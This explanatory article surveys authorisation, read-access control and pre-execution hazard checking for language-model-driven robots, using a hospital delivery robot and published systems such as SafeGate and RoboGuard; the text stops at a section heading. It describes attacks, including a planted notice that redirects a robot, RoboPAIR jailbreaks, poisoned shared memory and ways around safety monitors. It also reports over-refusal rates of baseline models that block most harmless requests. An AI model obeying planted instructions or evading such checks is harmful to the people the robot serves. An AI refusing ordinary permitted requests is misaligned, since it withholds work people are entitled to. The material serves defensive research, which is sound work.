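# Authorising robot actions before execution and controlling what data robots may read

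## Permission to act and permission to read

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with which resource. In a robot whose actions are planned by a language model, it determines whether each proposed action, such as driving to a room or closing a gripper, may run. It also determines which data the robot may read while planning. Besides the robot's own sensor readings, that data can include maps, notes and observations that other robots and people have put in a shared store. These two functions need separate mechanisms, because a robot can pass every check on its actions while reading records it isn't authorised to read.

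### From instruction to motion

The planner is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, that turns an instruction into proposed actions. *HoloAgent-O* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind running on real robots. A person speaks or types a request. The planning layer looks up relevant places and past events in memory, then breaks the request into ordered steps with preconditions. Each step becomes a typed skill call, for example `move_to(room=kitchen)` or `pick(object=mug)`, which names a capability of the robot and fills in its parameters. An executor dispatches the calls, and a low-level controller specific to that robot's body turns each one into wheel speeds or joint movements. Status messages go back to the planner so it can revise the plan when a grasp fails or something blocks the route.

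In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the robots' shared memory is a three-dimensional map. Every robot writes its detections, map updates and skill outcomes to the map, tagged with its identity, and the planning layer queries the map before dispatching anything. A wheeled robot can record where a mug stands, and a humanoid can fetch it later without searching. But the robots also share wrong or outdated entries this way, and a robot relying on an outdated location may drive to the wrong room.

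Checking actions before they run takes two more components, a normaliser and a verifier, between the planner and the executor. The *AuthGuard-R* design (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) compares each action with a mission the operator has signed. Planners may express actions as JSON, Python code or plain text, so the normaliser first rewrites each action as a structured record. The record has fields for the action type, the object, the source and destination, numeric parameters such as speed and force, the tool, and a provenance label, which identifies the channel (operator, camera, memory and so on) by which a value entered the system. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the normaliser rejects the action or asks for clarification. It must not replace an unknown object with the nearest known one. The verifier, which is outside the planner, then accepts, rejects or defers the structured action,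 and the executor passes on only actions the verifier has accepted.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the whole loop as a chain (time indices left out):

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

Here u is the user's task, m the memory and retrieved documents, o the raw observations, s the structured state of the world, h the model's internal reasoning, p the plan, a the executable action, r the robot's state during execution, and x the state of the physical surroundings, which supply the next observation. An action verifier inspects a several steps after the planner has taken in m, which is too late to decide what the planner should have received. In models that go straight from images and words to motor commands, s, h and p may also never appear in a form that anyone can inspect.

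### The hospital robot

Chepuri and Srivastava work with a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks it to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission allows the robot to drive along the public corridor, carry P1 and use its obstacle sensors. It does not allow the robot to enter private offices, record video, carry other packages or go to other stations. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or malicious. The planner treats it as an update and plans a safe route to Station 103.

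Chepuri and Srivastava treat shared memory as one of several untrusted inputs, but they do not provide the memory itself. Suppose the hospital runs several robots that all read from and write to one store. The store holds corridor maps, codes for locked doors, nurses' notes about patients, and camera observations labelled with a time and place. The delivery robot needs the corridor map and may need one door code, but it is unlikely to need a patient's diagnosis.

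### Principals, policies and enforcement points

Most of the vocabulary for describing permissions is about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a principal as the entity that a system grants authorisations to, and therefore as the unit of accountability. In the hospital, the operator, a nurse, each robot and each program on a robot can all be principals. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies, adds that software always acts on behalf of some person or organisation. This can affect what a robot is allowed to read. A robot that inherits the reading rights of the pharmacist who sent it may be entitled to open a patient note that it probably could not open with only its own rights.

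A policy is the set of machine-readable rules that settle such cases. An enforcement point is where the software applies the policy, and no action or read may bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard who checks each visitor's authority. A robot needs at least two enforcement points. Chepuri and Srivastava put theirs between the planner and the motors. In ROS 2, the open-source software on which many robots run, an enforcement program would sit in front of the action server so that raw model output never reaches an actuator. Reads need a separate enforcement point between the planner and the memory store, because the one at the motors doesn't check them.

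### Why check every access, and why grant so little

Saltzer and Schroeder require a check on every access to every object. They call this principle complete mediation and describe it as the primary underpinning of a protection system. Designers must therefore consider access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and find a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A robot breaks the principle if it reloads a half-finished plan after a crash and continues without a fresh check. Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the design, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that protection mechanisms should be small and simple.

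Saltzer and Schroeder are also suspicious of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. When a language-model planner retrieves a door code, the code stays in the text the model works from and acts like a remembered permission. If the ward withdraws the robot's right to that door at 14:10, the store can refuse the next request, but the planner still has the code. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem with files, where letting a user continue after revocation may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be very disruptive. They offer no general answer, and the choice is no easier when a robot is partway through delivering medicine.

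Default denial means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. In a large system, somebody will forget to write a rule for some object. A user who is wrongly refused a legitimate read will complain within the day, but a forgotten prohibition is easy to miss because everything appears to work. Failing closed, a related idea, means refusing a request when a check cannot finish, perhaps because the clock is wrong or the policy program has crashed. Chepuri and Srivastava apply this to ordinary mission actions but exempt a small set of emergency actions that the operator authorises in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and calling for help. Without the exemption, a failed check could leave the robot pressing on someone's arm. Failing closed also means that an attacker who wants to stop deliveries need only break the check.

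Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder write that it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They cite the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example. In the hospital, the planner can request that a door be opened without seeing the code, if a small door program fetches and uses it. A manipulated planner could still request the wrong door, but it could not reveal the code to a visitor.

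### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control, for which Ferraiolo and Kuhn introduced a formal model in 1992 according to NIST, attaches permissions to roles. Administrators assign users to the roles that fit their responsibilities, and can move a user to another role without changing either role's permissions (Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, 1995). A hospital could create a "delivery robot" role with the right to read corridor maps and assign each new robot to it on arrival. It would then not have to write a separate rule for every pair of robot and record, which would soon become too many to track.

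Roles fit poorly when the answer depends on circumstances. A delivery robot should have the code for a door on its current route, during its current mission, and at no other time. To say that with roles alone, an administrator would need a role for each route and time slot, and NIST's guide warns of just such a "role explosion". Attribute-based access control instead evaluates a rule at the moment of the request, using attributes of the requester, attributes of the object and conditions such as the time or place. For the door code the rule might be:

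permit read if record type = door code, and door ∈ current route, and mission = active, and time < 14:30

Role-based control is then a special case in which the role is the only attribute. In the guide's own hospital example, the system denies a read when the document's record type is "patient medical record" and the requester's personnel type is "non-medical support staff". It would presumably deny a delivery robot too, as it would a porter.

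The flexibility depends on somebody keeping the attributes correct. If a nurse's note is stored with the type "camera observation", the rule about medical records won't apply to it. Free text is harder to label, since one note may report both a spill outside Station 101 and the condition of the patient who caused it. NIST's guide allows attributes to attach to parts of an object, which would help, but a person or program would first have to divide the note.

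### Three questions about one delivery

A safety check determines whether an action is acceptably free of physical or other harm, whoever asked for it. Chepuri and Srivastava write it as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 when action a is safe in state s. Authorisation determines whether the action lies within what an entitled person or organisation has permitted. They write this as a ∈ Π(s, t), where Π(s, t) is the set of actions the mission permits in state s at time t. The controller moves the robot only when both conditions hold.

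Nothing in either expression refers to the records that the planner read. Read permission needs a function with other arguments, say R(p, d, c), which equals 1 when principal p may obtain record d in context c, and the memory store has to evaluate it at every retrieval, before an action a exists. All three answers can come apart:

| What happens | Is the action safe? | Is it authorised? | May the robot read the data? |
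|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes P1 to Station 101 along the public corridor, using the corridor map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot obeys the printed notice and takes P1 to Station 103 | Yes | No | Yes, the notice hangs in a public corridor |
| The robot takes P1 to Station 101 but does not slow down when a bed rolls out of a side room | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot takes P1 to Station 101, and on the way the planner retrieves the diagnosis of a patient there | Yes | Yes | No |
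| The robot retrieves the code of a private office and cuts through it to arrive before 14:30 | Yes | No | No |

The diagnosis case is the one that action checks cannot catch. A search of the shared memory for "Station 101" can easily return patient notes, including a diagnosis, along with the map. The robot still delivers P1 to Station 101 on time, so a safety check and an authorisation check both correctly accept the action. But the diagnosis is now in the planner's working text, and from there it may pass into a log, a spoken answer to a visitor or, if the model runs remotely, another company's server.

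Denying a robot access to data can also create safety risks. Suppose a nurse has noted that a patient near Station 101 is unsteady and tends to step into the corridor. A robot that cannot read patient notes will miss this warning. It is probably better to keep the reason in the note and put an instruction to drive slowly near Station 101 in a separate record that the robot is allowed to read. Somebody then has to write that record and delete it when the patient goes home.

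### Confidentiality and integrity

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and note that an intruder can modify a record without seeing it. Later writers call these concerns confidentiality and integrity. For a robot that acts on what it reads, integrity has to cover what a record may influence as well as whether someone has tampered with it.

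The printed notice raises only an integrity problem. Anyone in the corridor may read it, and the harm comes from letting it change the robot's destination. Chepuri and Srivastava limit what each source can affect, so text from a camera may describe the surroundings but may not alter a field of the mission, however clear and reasonable it appears. The diagnosis raises only a confidentiality problem, because it does not influence the robot's actions. A door code raises both problems, because an unauthorised reader can use it and a forged code can leave the robot stuck outside a door.

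Action checks mostly protect integrity. They compare the planner's output with what the operator permitted. A bad influence on the planner can do damage only by producing a wrong destination, object or speed, and the verifier can stop it at that point. Action checks protect confidentiality only where the action itself discloses information, such as starting a video recording or speaking a sentence aloud. The records these checks produce can also leak. Chepuri and Srivastava design their audit log so that any alteration is detectable, but they point out that this does not keep the log secret, and they recommend encrypting the sensitive fields and restricting read access by role.

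Research so far has focused mostly on controlling actions. Of the 61 defence studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 46 cover the interface through which a model issues actions, code or tool calls, and 2 cover context, memory and retrieval. A study can count under several headings, and Liu and colleagues caution that the totals reflect research attention, not danger. The imbalance is still large, and it may understate how neglected confidentiality is, because the attacks they describe under the memory heading plant content for the model to act on, which again threatens integrity rather than confidentiality.

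## Checking commands, plans and motions for hazards

A program can check a person's command for hazards before the planner starts work, the finished plan before its first step, or each short motion before the motors run it. An early check is easy to act on because nothing has moved yet, but it has little information. For example, the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" leaves out the lid on the cup, the toys in the hallway and the daughter's age.

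Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which starts by checking the command. They argue that many existing checks compare plans with constraints that engineers wrote in advance, and so miss any danger the engineers did not think of. SafeGate instead has a language model look for dangers in each new command, then applies fixed rules to the dangers it lists. Largely the same group had earlier built SafePlan, which uses formal logic and chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

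### Twelve places to look for a hazard

SafeGate takes its definitions from ISO 12100, an international standard on machinery safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation arises when a person comes within the hazard's reach. Hot coffee on a high shelf is only a hazard, but on a low table next to a toddler it creates a hazardous situation.

The language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and a statement of what the robot can do. It then checks for hazards in each of twelve combinations of three levels and four categories. The first level considers only the command, the second adds the scene, and the third adds the person. Physical hazards include burns and collisions, and psychological hazards include fear and loss of privacy. A hazard is operational if the task exceeds what the robot can do safely,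 and consequential if the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind, such as a box in a walkway. Obi and colleagues quote the coffee command without analysing it, so the entries below are only one plausible result.

| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | Coffee can scald | None | The gripper may tilt a full cup | A hot cup stands unattended |
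| With the scene | Toys in the hallway could cause a spill | The robot enters a bedroom unannounced | The hallway is too dark for the camera | The only free surface is a low table |
| With the person | A small child could pull the cup over | A small child may fear the robot | The daughter's position is unknown | A small child drinks caffeine |

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything can prevent it, and how certain the identification is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision. The prompt instructs the model to report an unknown property of the person instead of assuming it is harmless.

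The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. Obi and colleagues wrote the first version, drawing on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A template for scalds might have blanks for the container and the person, followed by the conditions that prevent a scald. SafeGate would fill the blanks with "coffee cup" and "daughter". A hazard that fits no template counts as unmapped.

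### Authorise, defer or reject

SafeGate decides by checking the rules below in order and stopping at the first one whose condition holds. This step does not use a language model. The severity threshold is "high" by default.

| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing can prevent a hazard at or above the severity threshold | Reject |
| 2 | Nobody knows whether such a hazard is preventable | Defer and ask the user |
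| 3 | A listed hazard has no template | Defer until someone writes a template |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask the user |
| 5 | A hazard of critical severity is uncertain | Defer and ask the user |
| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

Suppose the profile does not give the daughter's age. The model lists the scald as severe but preventable with a lid, every hazard has a template, and the model marks the age as a critical missing fact. The first three conditions are false and the fourth is true, so SafeGate asks how old the daughter is. It can then rerun the hazard analysis with the user's answer.

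SafeGate's rules give an unmapped hazard priority over a missing fact, so it can request a template that isn't needed. If the library has no template for caffeine, SafeGate stops and prompts the user to write one before requesting the daughter's age, even though the template would be unnecessary if she were thirty.

If the profile says she is thirty, the hazards specific to small children no longer apply, a lid prevents the scald, and SafeGate authorises the delivery. If it says she is two, the decision depends on how the model labels the scald. The model may label it unpreventable, since a toddler can pull off a lid, and SafeGate then rejects the command. Or the model may label it preventable provided the coffee cools first, and SafeGate then authorises the delivery with a condition on temperature. Both labels seem defensible. The rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report,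 but a language model produces the report, which may differ from one run to the next.

### The contract and the solver

For an authorised command, SafeGate collects the conditions from all the matching templates into a task safety contract. The contract has three parts. For the thirty-year-old's coffee they might be:

- Invariant, which must hold at every step: if the robot is holding a hot cup, the cup has a lid.
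- Guard, which must hold before a particular action: before the robot lets go of the cup, the cup is standing on a flat surface.
- Abort condition, which must never become true: a child is within one metre while the robot is holding a hot cup.

SafeGate first gives the planner the contract in ordinary language so the planner can try to comply. It then steps through the resulting plan without executing it, tracking where the robot and objects are, what is hot or sharp, how close people are, which doors are open and which switches are on. If s₀, s₁, … are the predicted states and aᵢ is the action that leads from sᵢ₋₁ to sᵢ, the plan passes when every sᵢ satisfies all invariants, every sᵢ₋₁ satisfies the guards for aᵢ, and no sᵢ satisfies an abort condition. A plan that begins with `pick(cup)` fails at s₁ if the cup has no lid. The planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan,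 and if they all fail, SafeGate changes its decision to reject.

Obi and colleagues use Z3, a constraint solver, for this check. A constraint solver takes logical and arithmetical statements containing unknowns and either finds values that make them all true at once or proves that none exist. To check a plan, a program encodes the plan as such statements and adds the statement that some condition of the contract fails. Any values the solver finds then describe a way for the plan to go wrong.

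Say the coffee starts at 85 °C and cools by 2 °C a minute, the delivery takes between 3 and 10 minutes, and the contract allows at most 60 °C at handover. The program gives the solver these statements:

T = 85 − 2t, 3 ≤ t ≤ 10, T > 60

The solver can return t = 3 and T = 79, a counterexample to the plan. If the planner adds a 15-minute wait, t lies between 18 and 25 and T between 35 and 49, so the statements have no solution and the plan passes. The proof covers every possible delivery time, which a few trial runs could not do, but it depends entirely on the cooling rate being right. Obi and colleagues do not describe how they translate contracts for Z3. Many of the properties they track, such as whether a door is open, would need only a simple comparison, so it is unclear how much of the checking Z3 does.

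During execution, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. A violation halts the robot, and the monitor then refuses every further action so that the planner cannot override the halt. But if `move_to(bedroom)` takes a minute, a child can walk up to the robot between these checks. And a robot that halts with a hot cup in its gripper cannot put the cup down, because putting it down is also an action. The emergency actions that Chepuri and Srivastava authorise in advance would help with that second problem.

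### What the SafeGate tests measured

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stages on 230 synthetic commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. (The published rates imply 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, one short of 230.) They compared SafeGate with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each given a single prompt asking it to authorise, defer or reject. The other two baselines, SELP and RoboGuard, can only accept or refuse. SELP is a planner that derives constraints from the text of the command, and RoboGuard was designed to check plans (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

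| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Harmless commands refused or deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26.0% | 14.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 25.3% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked 6 of the 83 harmless commands, while GPT-4o on its own blocked 40. This supports the claim that SafeGate raises fewer false alarms, which matters because a robot that questions half of all ordinary requests would soon annoy its owner. But GPT-4o also accepted no unsafe commands, so the test gives no evidence that SafeGate's twelve-part analysis finds hazards that a plain prompt would miss.

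SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands. It should have asked for more information about all 46, but did so for only 13, compared with 42 for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate can resolve some of these commands by reasoning, but concede that its deferrals need further work. They do not report how many of the other 33 it authorised. The zero in the table covers only the commands that experts labelled unsafe, so a robot could still have carried out many commands that it should have queried.

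Even for clearly unsafe commands, zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The same group supplied both the commands and the hazard templates, so the templates may fit these commands better than they would fit a stranger's. Both language models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the baseline results might be quite different today.

The second test used AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. Obi and colleagues set up 30 hazardous scenarios, ten of each of three types: harmless elements that became dangerous in combination, commands that left out a critical fact, and actions that succeeded but created a later danger. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios with missing facts but did better on the other two types. A system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly,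 because every scenario was hazardous.

Obi and colleagues give only qualitative results for their tests on a physical robot. They say that the templates helped to stop unsafe commands, that the system requested new templates when it detected unmapped hazards, and that the invariants were useful during execution. Without counts of tasks, false alarms or missed violations, it is hard to tell how well the contracts work once a robot is moving.

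### RoboGuard checks plans against a map

RoboGuard did poorly above partly because the test gave it commands instead of the plans it was built to check. A designer configures it with rules in ordinary language. Ravichandran and colleagues used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot works, a language model separate from the planner applies these rules to a map of regions, objects and the paths between them. This model never receives the user's prompt, so a user who has tricked the planner cannot directly use the same trick on this model.

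The model writes its results in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and an exclamation mark means "not". If region_1 is a construction area, the model might write:

G(!goto(region_1))

RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and", then converts the result into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the plan's actions one at a time. For the formula above, the automaton starts in an accepting state. The action `goto(region_2)` keeps it there, while `goto(region_1)` moves it to a rejecting state that it cannot leave. RoboGuard lets the plan run if the automaton is in an accepting state after the last action, and otherwise substitutes behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas.

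Ravichandran and colleagues tested this design with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit and driving into someone. They wrote seventy prompts and tried each in three simulated environments. The most effective attack was RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful request until the planner complies. It succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it, and the planner still carried out all the harmless tasks. When the attacker could inspect RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a wheeled Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and with none when it was in use.

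These figures do not really conflict with the 39% that Obi and colleagues found. A command to run a person over plainly breaks one of the three rules, but "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" breaks none of them and may still be dangerous if the bottle contains bleach.

RoboGuard also depends on its map. In one physical trial, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard added a constraint against hitting anyone only after the robot detected a person. This is sensible when the robot builds its own map, but in a hospital where several robots write to one store, a wrong or missing entry from any of them could remove a constraint for all the others. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures, and leave that problem to safeguards on perception.

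### RoboSafe adds recent history

Ravichandran and colleagues found that their model sometimes missed constraints involving time. Turning on a stove and walking away from it may each be safe alone, but doing one after the other can start a fire. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a checker that keeps a record of recent actions to catch such cases. The checker treats the planner as a black box, uses a separate vision-language model to write short Python tests, and runs them before each action.

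One set of tests concerns the present scene. Before the robot turns on a microwave, RoboSafe checks whether a fork is inside. To write such a test, the model draws on stored examples of safe and risky situations, which RoboSafe ranks by a weighted score:

score = ω × [λ × (similarity of action) + (1 − λ) × (similarity of context)]

The factor λ sets how much the action counts relative to its surroundings. The weight ω is larger for the rarer label in the memory, because the many harmless examples would otherwise outweigh the few risky ones.

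The tests on recent history come from the instruction at the start of the task. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as removing the fork before switching on the microwave. An obligation sets a deadline, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. An adjacency rule requires the second action immediately after the first. RoboSafe blocks an action if a test on the present scene detects a danger. If the robot has missed an obligation, RoboSafe inserts the missing action into the plan and lets the robot continue. This is better for a forgotten stove than SafeGate's permanent halt, which would leave the stove on.

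In simulated household tasks with three planners, *RoboSafe* reduced risky behaviour by 36.8% compared with leading earlier defences, and the planners completed harmless tasks almost as well as before. It was also tested on a physical robot arm.

Two details of the design look fragile. Deadlines count steps, not seconds, so a robot that turns on the stove and then spends one step crossing a large building is still within the limit. RoboSafe also adds its own tests to the long-term memory as long as they run without errors, even if they check the wrong thing, and later searches may retrieve these faulty tests as models to follow.

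### Motions that have no name

All of these systems need named actions. A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, which it produces in short batches called action chunks. A chunk might consist of five small arm movements, none labelled `pick` or `cup`, so there is no symbol a guard could apply to.

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to score each chunk before it runs. The network receives the instruction, the images, the robot's joint state and the proposed chunk. It outputs a confidence that the chunk is valid and an estimate of the chunk's reinforcement-learning advantage. If the confidence is below 0.275, the system requests another chunk from the action model, up to a limit of five.

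The training labels show what "valid" means here. Sun and colleagues took them from a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward a robot can expect from a given situation. For a chunk of K steps they calculate:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᴷ·H·V(after) − V(before)

Each r is the reward for one step, V is the critic's estimate, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. H is 0 if the robot collides with something or drops an object during the chunk, and 1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues then subtract a penalty from the scores of chunks shortly before a failure, since a bad grip may not cause a drop until several steps later. They rescale the scores within each task and count a chunk as valid unless its score is more than 0.21 standard deviations below the task's average.

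They tested the system on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, with 10,000 attempts in each of its four suites. Average success rose from 30.79% to 37.62%. Success rates varied widely between suites, rising from 1.14% to 3.95% in the suite that varies the objects and from 72.25% to 81.26% in the suite that varies the goals. Choosing at random among several chunks gave almost no benefit, so the gain comes from the scoring. On six tasks that the action model already handled well, success rose from 86.51% to 90.72%.

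Scoring one chunk takes 183.9 milliseconds on average. Because rejected chunks also need replacements, the average time per decision rises from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds, which is slow if a person steps in front of the arm. On a separate test set, the scorer let through 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. In the original training data, only about one chunk in twenty was invalid. At that frequency, the same error rates would mean nearly half of rejected chunks were valid.

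These results mostly concern how well the robot does its task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, explains that LIBERO defines success as a true-or-false test on the simulator's state, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. An arm that knocks over a glass on the way can still pass. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. In *Pre-VLA*, collisions and drops lower the score only through their effect on expected reward, and the benchmark has no separate measure of harm.

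The score is an even weaker guide to whether an action is permitted, because the network scores a chunk against the instruction it receives, regardless of who wrote that instruction. If a forged notice has changed the hospital robot's instruction to name Station 103, a smooth motion towards Station 103 should score well.

If all five candidates fail the check, the system still runs the one with the highest estimated advantage, so it fails open when used as a safety check. It also skips the check for the first twenty steps of a task. Both choices make sense on a benchmark, where a robot that stops has failed anyway.

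Control engineers have older methods for checking motions that have no name, and these generally work by stopping the robot. In one approach that Wan and colleagues describe, a program calculates in advance every position the robot could reach while following any of a family of motions, allowing for controller errors. Every motion in the family ends with the robot braking to a standstill, so if no new motion passes the check, the robot stops by finishing the last approved one. The safety guarantee is strong if the model of the robot's dynamics and the obstacle positions are accurate, but the method may reject safe motions.

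Wan and colleagues find a general trade-off between learned scorers and written rules or formal methods. Learned scorers take little compute to query and work on almost any motion, but the quality of their scores is limited by their training data. Written rules and formal methods give results that people can inspect and sometimes prove, but only if someone has written the right rule and the robot can measure what the rule refers to.

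### Trying the motion in a simulation first

A simulated twin, a working model of the robot and its surroundings, can be used to check motions that have no names against written conditions. In *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026), a language model writes the twin as a program, using images from the robot's cameras. A planning model then generates the next chunk of motion and the results it should produce, such as the bread being inside the toaster slot. The robot executes the chunk only if, in the simulation, it stays within the robot's limits and produces those results. The task ends after two consecutive rounds without an acceptable chunk.

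Unlike a score from *Pre-VLA*, a refusal here comes with a reason, such as a slice of bread ending up on the table. The twin also contains positions and distances, so it could in principle be used to test a contract condition such as "no child within one metre of the hot cup" on movements that have no names, although Wen and Wang don't try this.

The simulation can be wrong. In one attempt the gripper lifted a slice of bread in the twin, so the motion passed, but the real slice stayed in its rack. The planning model compared the measurements with the prediction and reduced the bread's thickness in the twin from 20 to 12 millimetres. Replaying the failed motion in the twin then reproduced the slip, and the error in the bread's predicted depth fell from 201 to 11 millimetres. The system accepts such a correction only if no measured error grows by more than a set tolerance. This is a good way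 to improve the next attempt, but if the robot had been handling boiling water, the first attempt would already have caused harm.

It is also very slow. In a towel-handling task, the robot moved for seconds at a time, but each round of planning took three to six minutes and rebuilding the twin took about twenty minutes, so Wen and Wang restrict the system to slow tasks. They also note that the check uses a single best estimate of the scene and doesn't limit contact forces, so a motion could pass and still squeeze someone's hand too hard. They have not yet systematically compared the system with others.

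### Hazards that nobody lists

The fixed rules in SafeGate can only act on what the language model gives them. The coffee might be for an adult daughter who has just had hand surgery, which neither the profile nor the scene description mentions. If the model lists her grip strength as a critical unknown, SafeGate asks about it. If the model lists neither the hazard nor the missing fact, the first five rules don't apply to it and SafeGate authorises the delivery. The contract then contains no condition about her hand, so neither the plan check nor the monitor tests for one. If the model lists nothing at all, the contract is empty and every plan satisfies it.

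SafeGate defers when a listed hazard has no template, when a critical fact is missing, or when a severe hazard is uncertain. The prompt also directs the model to consider each of the twelve combinations, which probably makes omissions less likely. Deferral handles only the gaps that the model notices, and the low rate of deferral on ambiguous commands suggests that unnoticed gaps may be common.

Deferral also gives the user a good deal of power over safety. When a hazard has no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one, and Obi and colleagues don't describe any review of the new template. A user who just wants the coffee delivered could write one with hardly any conditions.

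RoboGuard provides the clearest measurement of how much the listing step matters. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that it always enforces the formulas it receives, and they attribute the remaining failures to formulas that the model omitted or got wrong. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. They then changed how the model wrote its formulas but left the logical check unchanged, so the proof held throughout. Successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random.

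*RoboSafe* and *D-World* have the same gap because a language model writes the tests in both. In *D-World*, the planning model itself defines what a successful motion should look like, and a planner that has missed a danger is unlikely to write a test for it.

SafeGate's last rule authorises anything that the other rules have not caught, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying permission by default. Default denial would be difficult here because, unlike the few things a delivery robot may do, the circumstances in which bringing someone a drink is harmless cannot all be listed. A household robot that blocks 88% of harmless requests, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, is close to useless.

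A more modest fix would be to include some conditions, such as a speed limit near people and a requirement to keep open containers level, in every contract regardless of what the model reports. The monitor would then always have something to check. Such conditions could prevent a collision or a spill, but they would not reveal that the daughter can't hold the cup.

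## Checking each action against a signed mission

Hazard checks won't stop the hospital robot from going to Station 103, because the trip is physically safe. Chepuri and Srivastava use the term "safety-compliant mission hijacking" for attacks that change what a robot does while keeping every action physically acceptable. An attacker could also make the robot carry a similar-looking package, cut through a private office or start filming.

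Standing permissions don't help much either. The same robot probably delivers to Station 103 on other days, so a rule that lets delivery robots visit nurse stations would allow this trip too. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same gap in software agents, where a tool call can satisfy the fixed access rules and still fall outside the user's current request. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot governance, has a separate failure category for robots that use a capability they have but may not use in the current task.

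AuthGuard-R therefore takes its permissions from a mission token, a signed record that covers one robot and one task. *Privaros* (2020), a privacy framework for delivery drones, describes an earlier Indian scheme in which the aviation authority reviews a flight path and signs a permission, and the drone takes off only after validating the signature. AuthGuard-R goes further by checking every action against the token, including those after departure.

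### From a request to a mission token

A program called the mission compiler turns the operator's sentence into a structured record. A language model may draft the record, but the draft takes effect only after it passes fixed format checks and the operator confirms it. If the operator writes "bring the package to the office" and the building has several offices, the compiler must prompt the operator to choose one. For a request to inspect a room, it should prompt the operator to specify whether the robot may record images, store them or send them over a network. The compiler then shows the operator a short version of the record that highlights any permission with a privacy or physical risk.

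The finished mission M identifies the robot, the issuer and the mission itself, and lists the permitted actions, objects, regions and numeric limits. It also contains guards, which are conditions on the robot's state, such as "P1 is on board". The remaining fields are an expiry time, the approval rules for risky actions, a version number and a nonce, which is a value the compiler never reuses. The operator's original sentence stays in the record for people to read later, but it does not affect the checks.

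The operator's software then signs the mission:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Encode writes the mission M as a byte string in a fixed format, so the same mission always produces the same string. The symbol ‖ joins two strings. The tag is a constant label that prevents a signature made for another purpose from passing as a mission signature. H is a hash function, which reduces a string of any length to a short fingerprint. Sign uses the operator's secret key to produce the signature σ, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone changes "Station 101" to "Station 103" in the record, the fingerprint changes and the old signature is no longer valid.

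### What happens after the robot reads the notice

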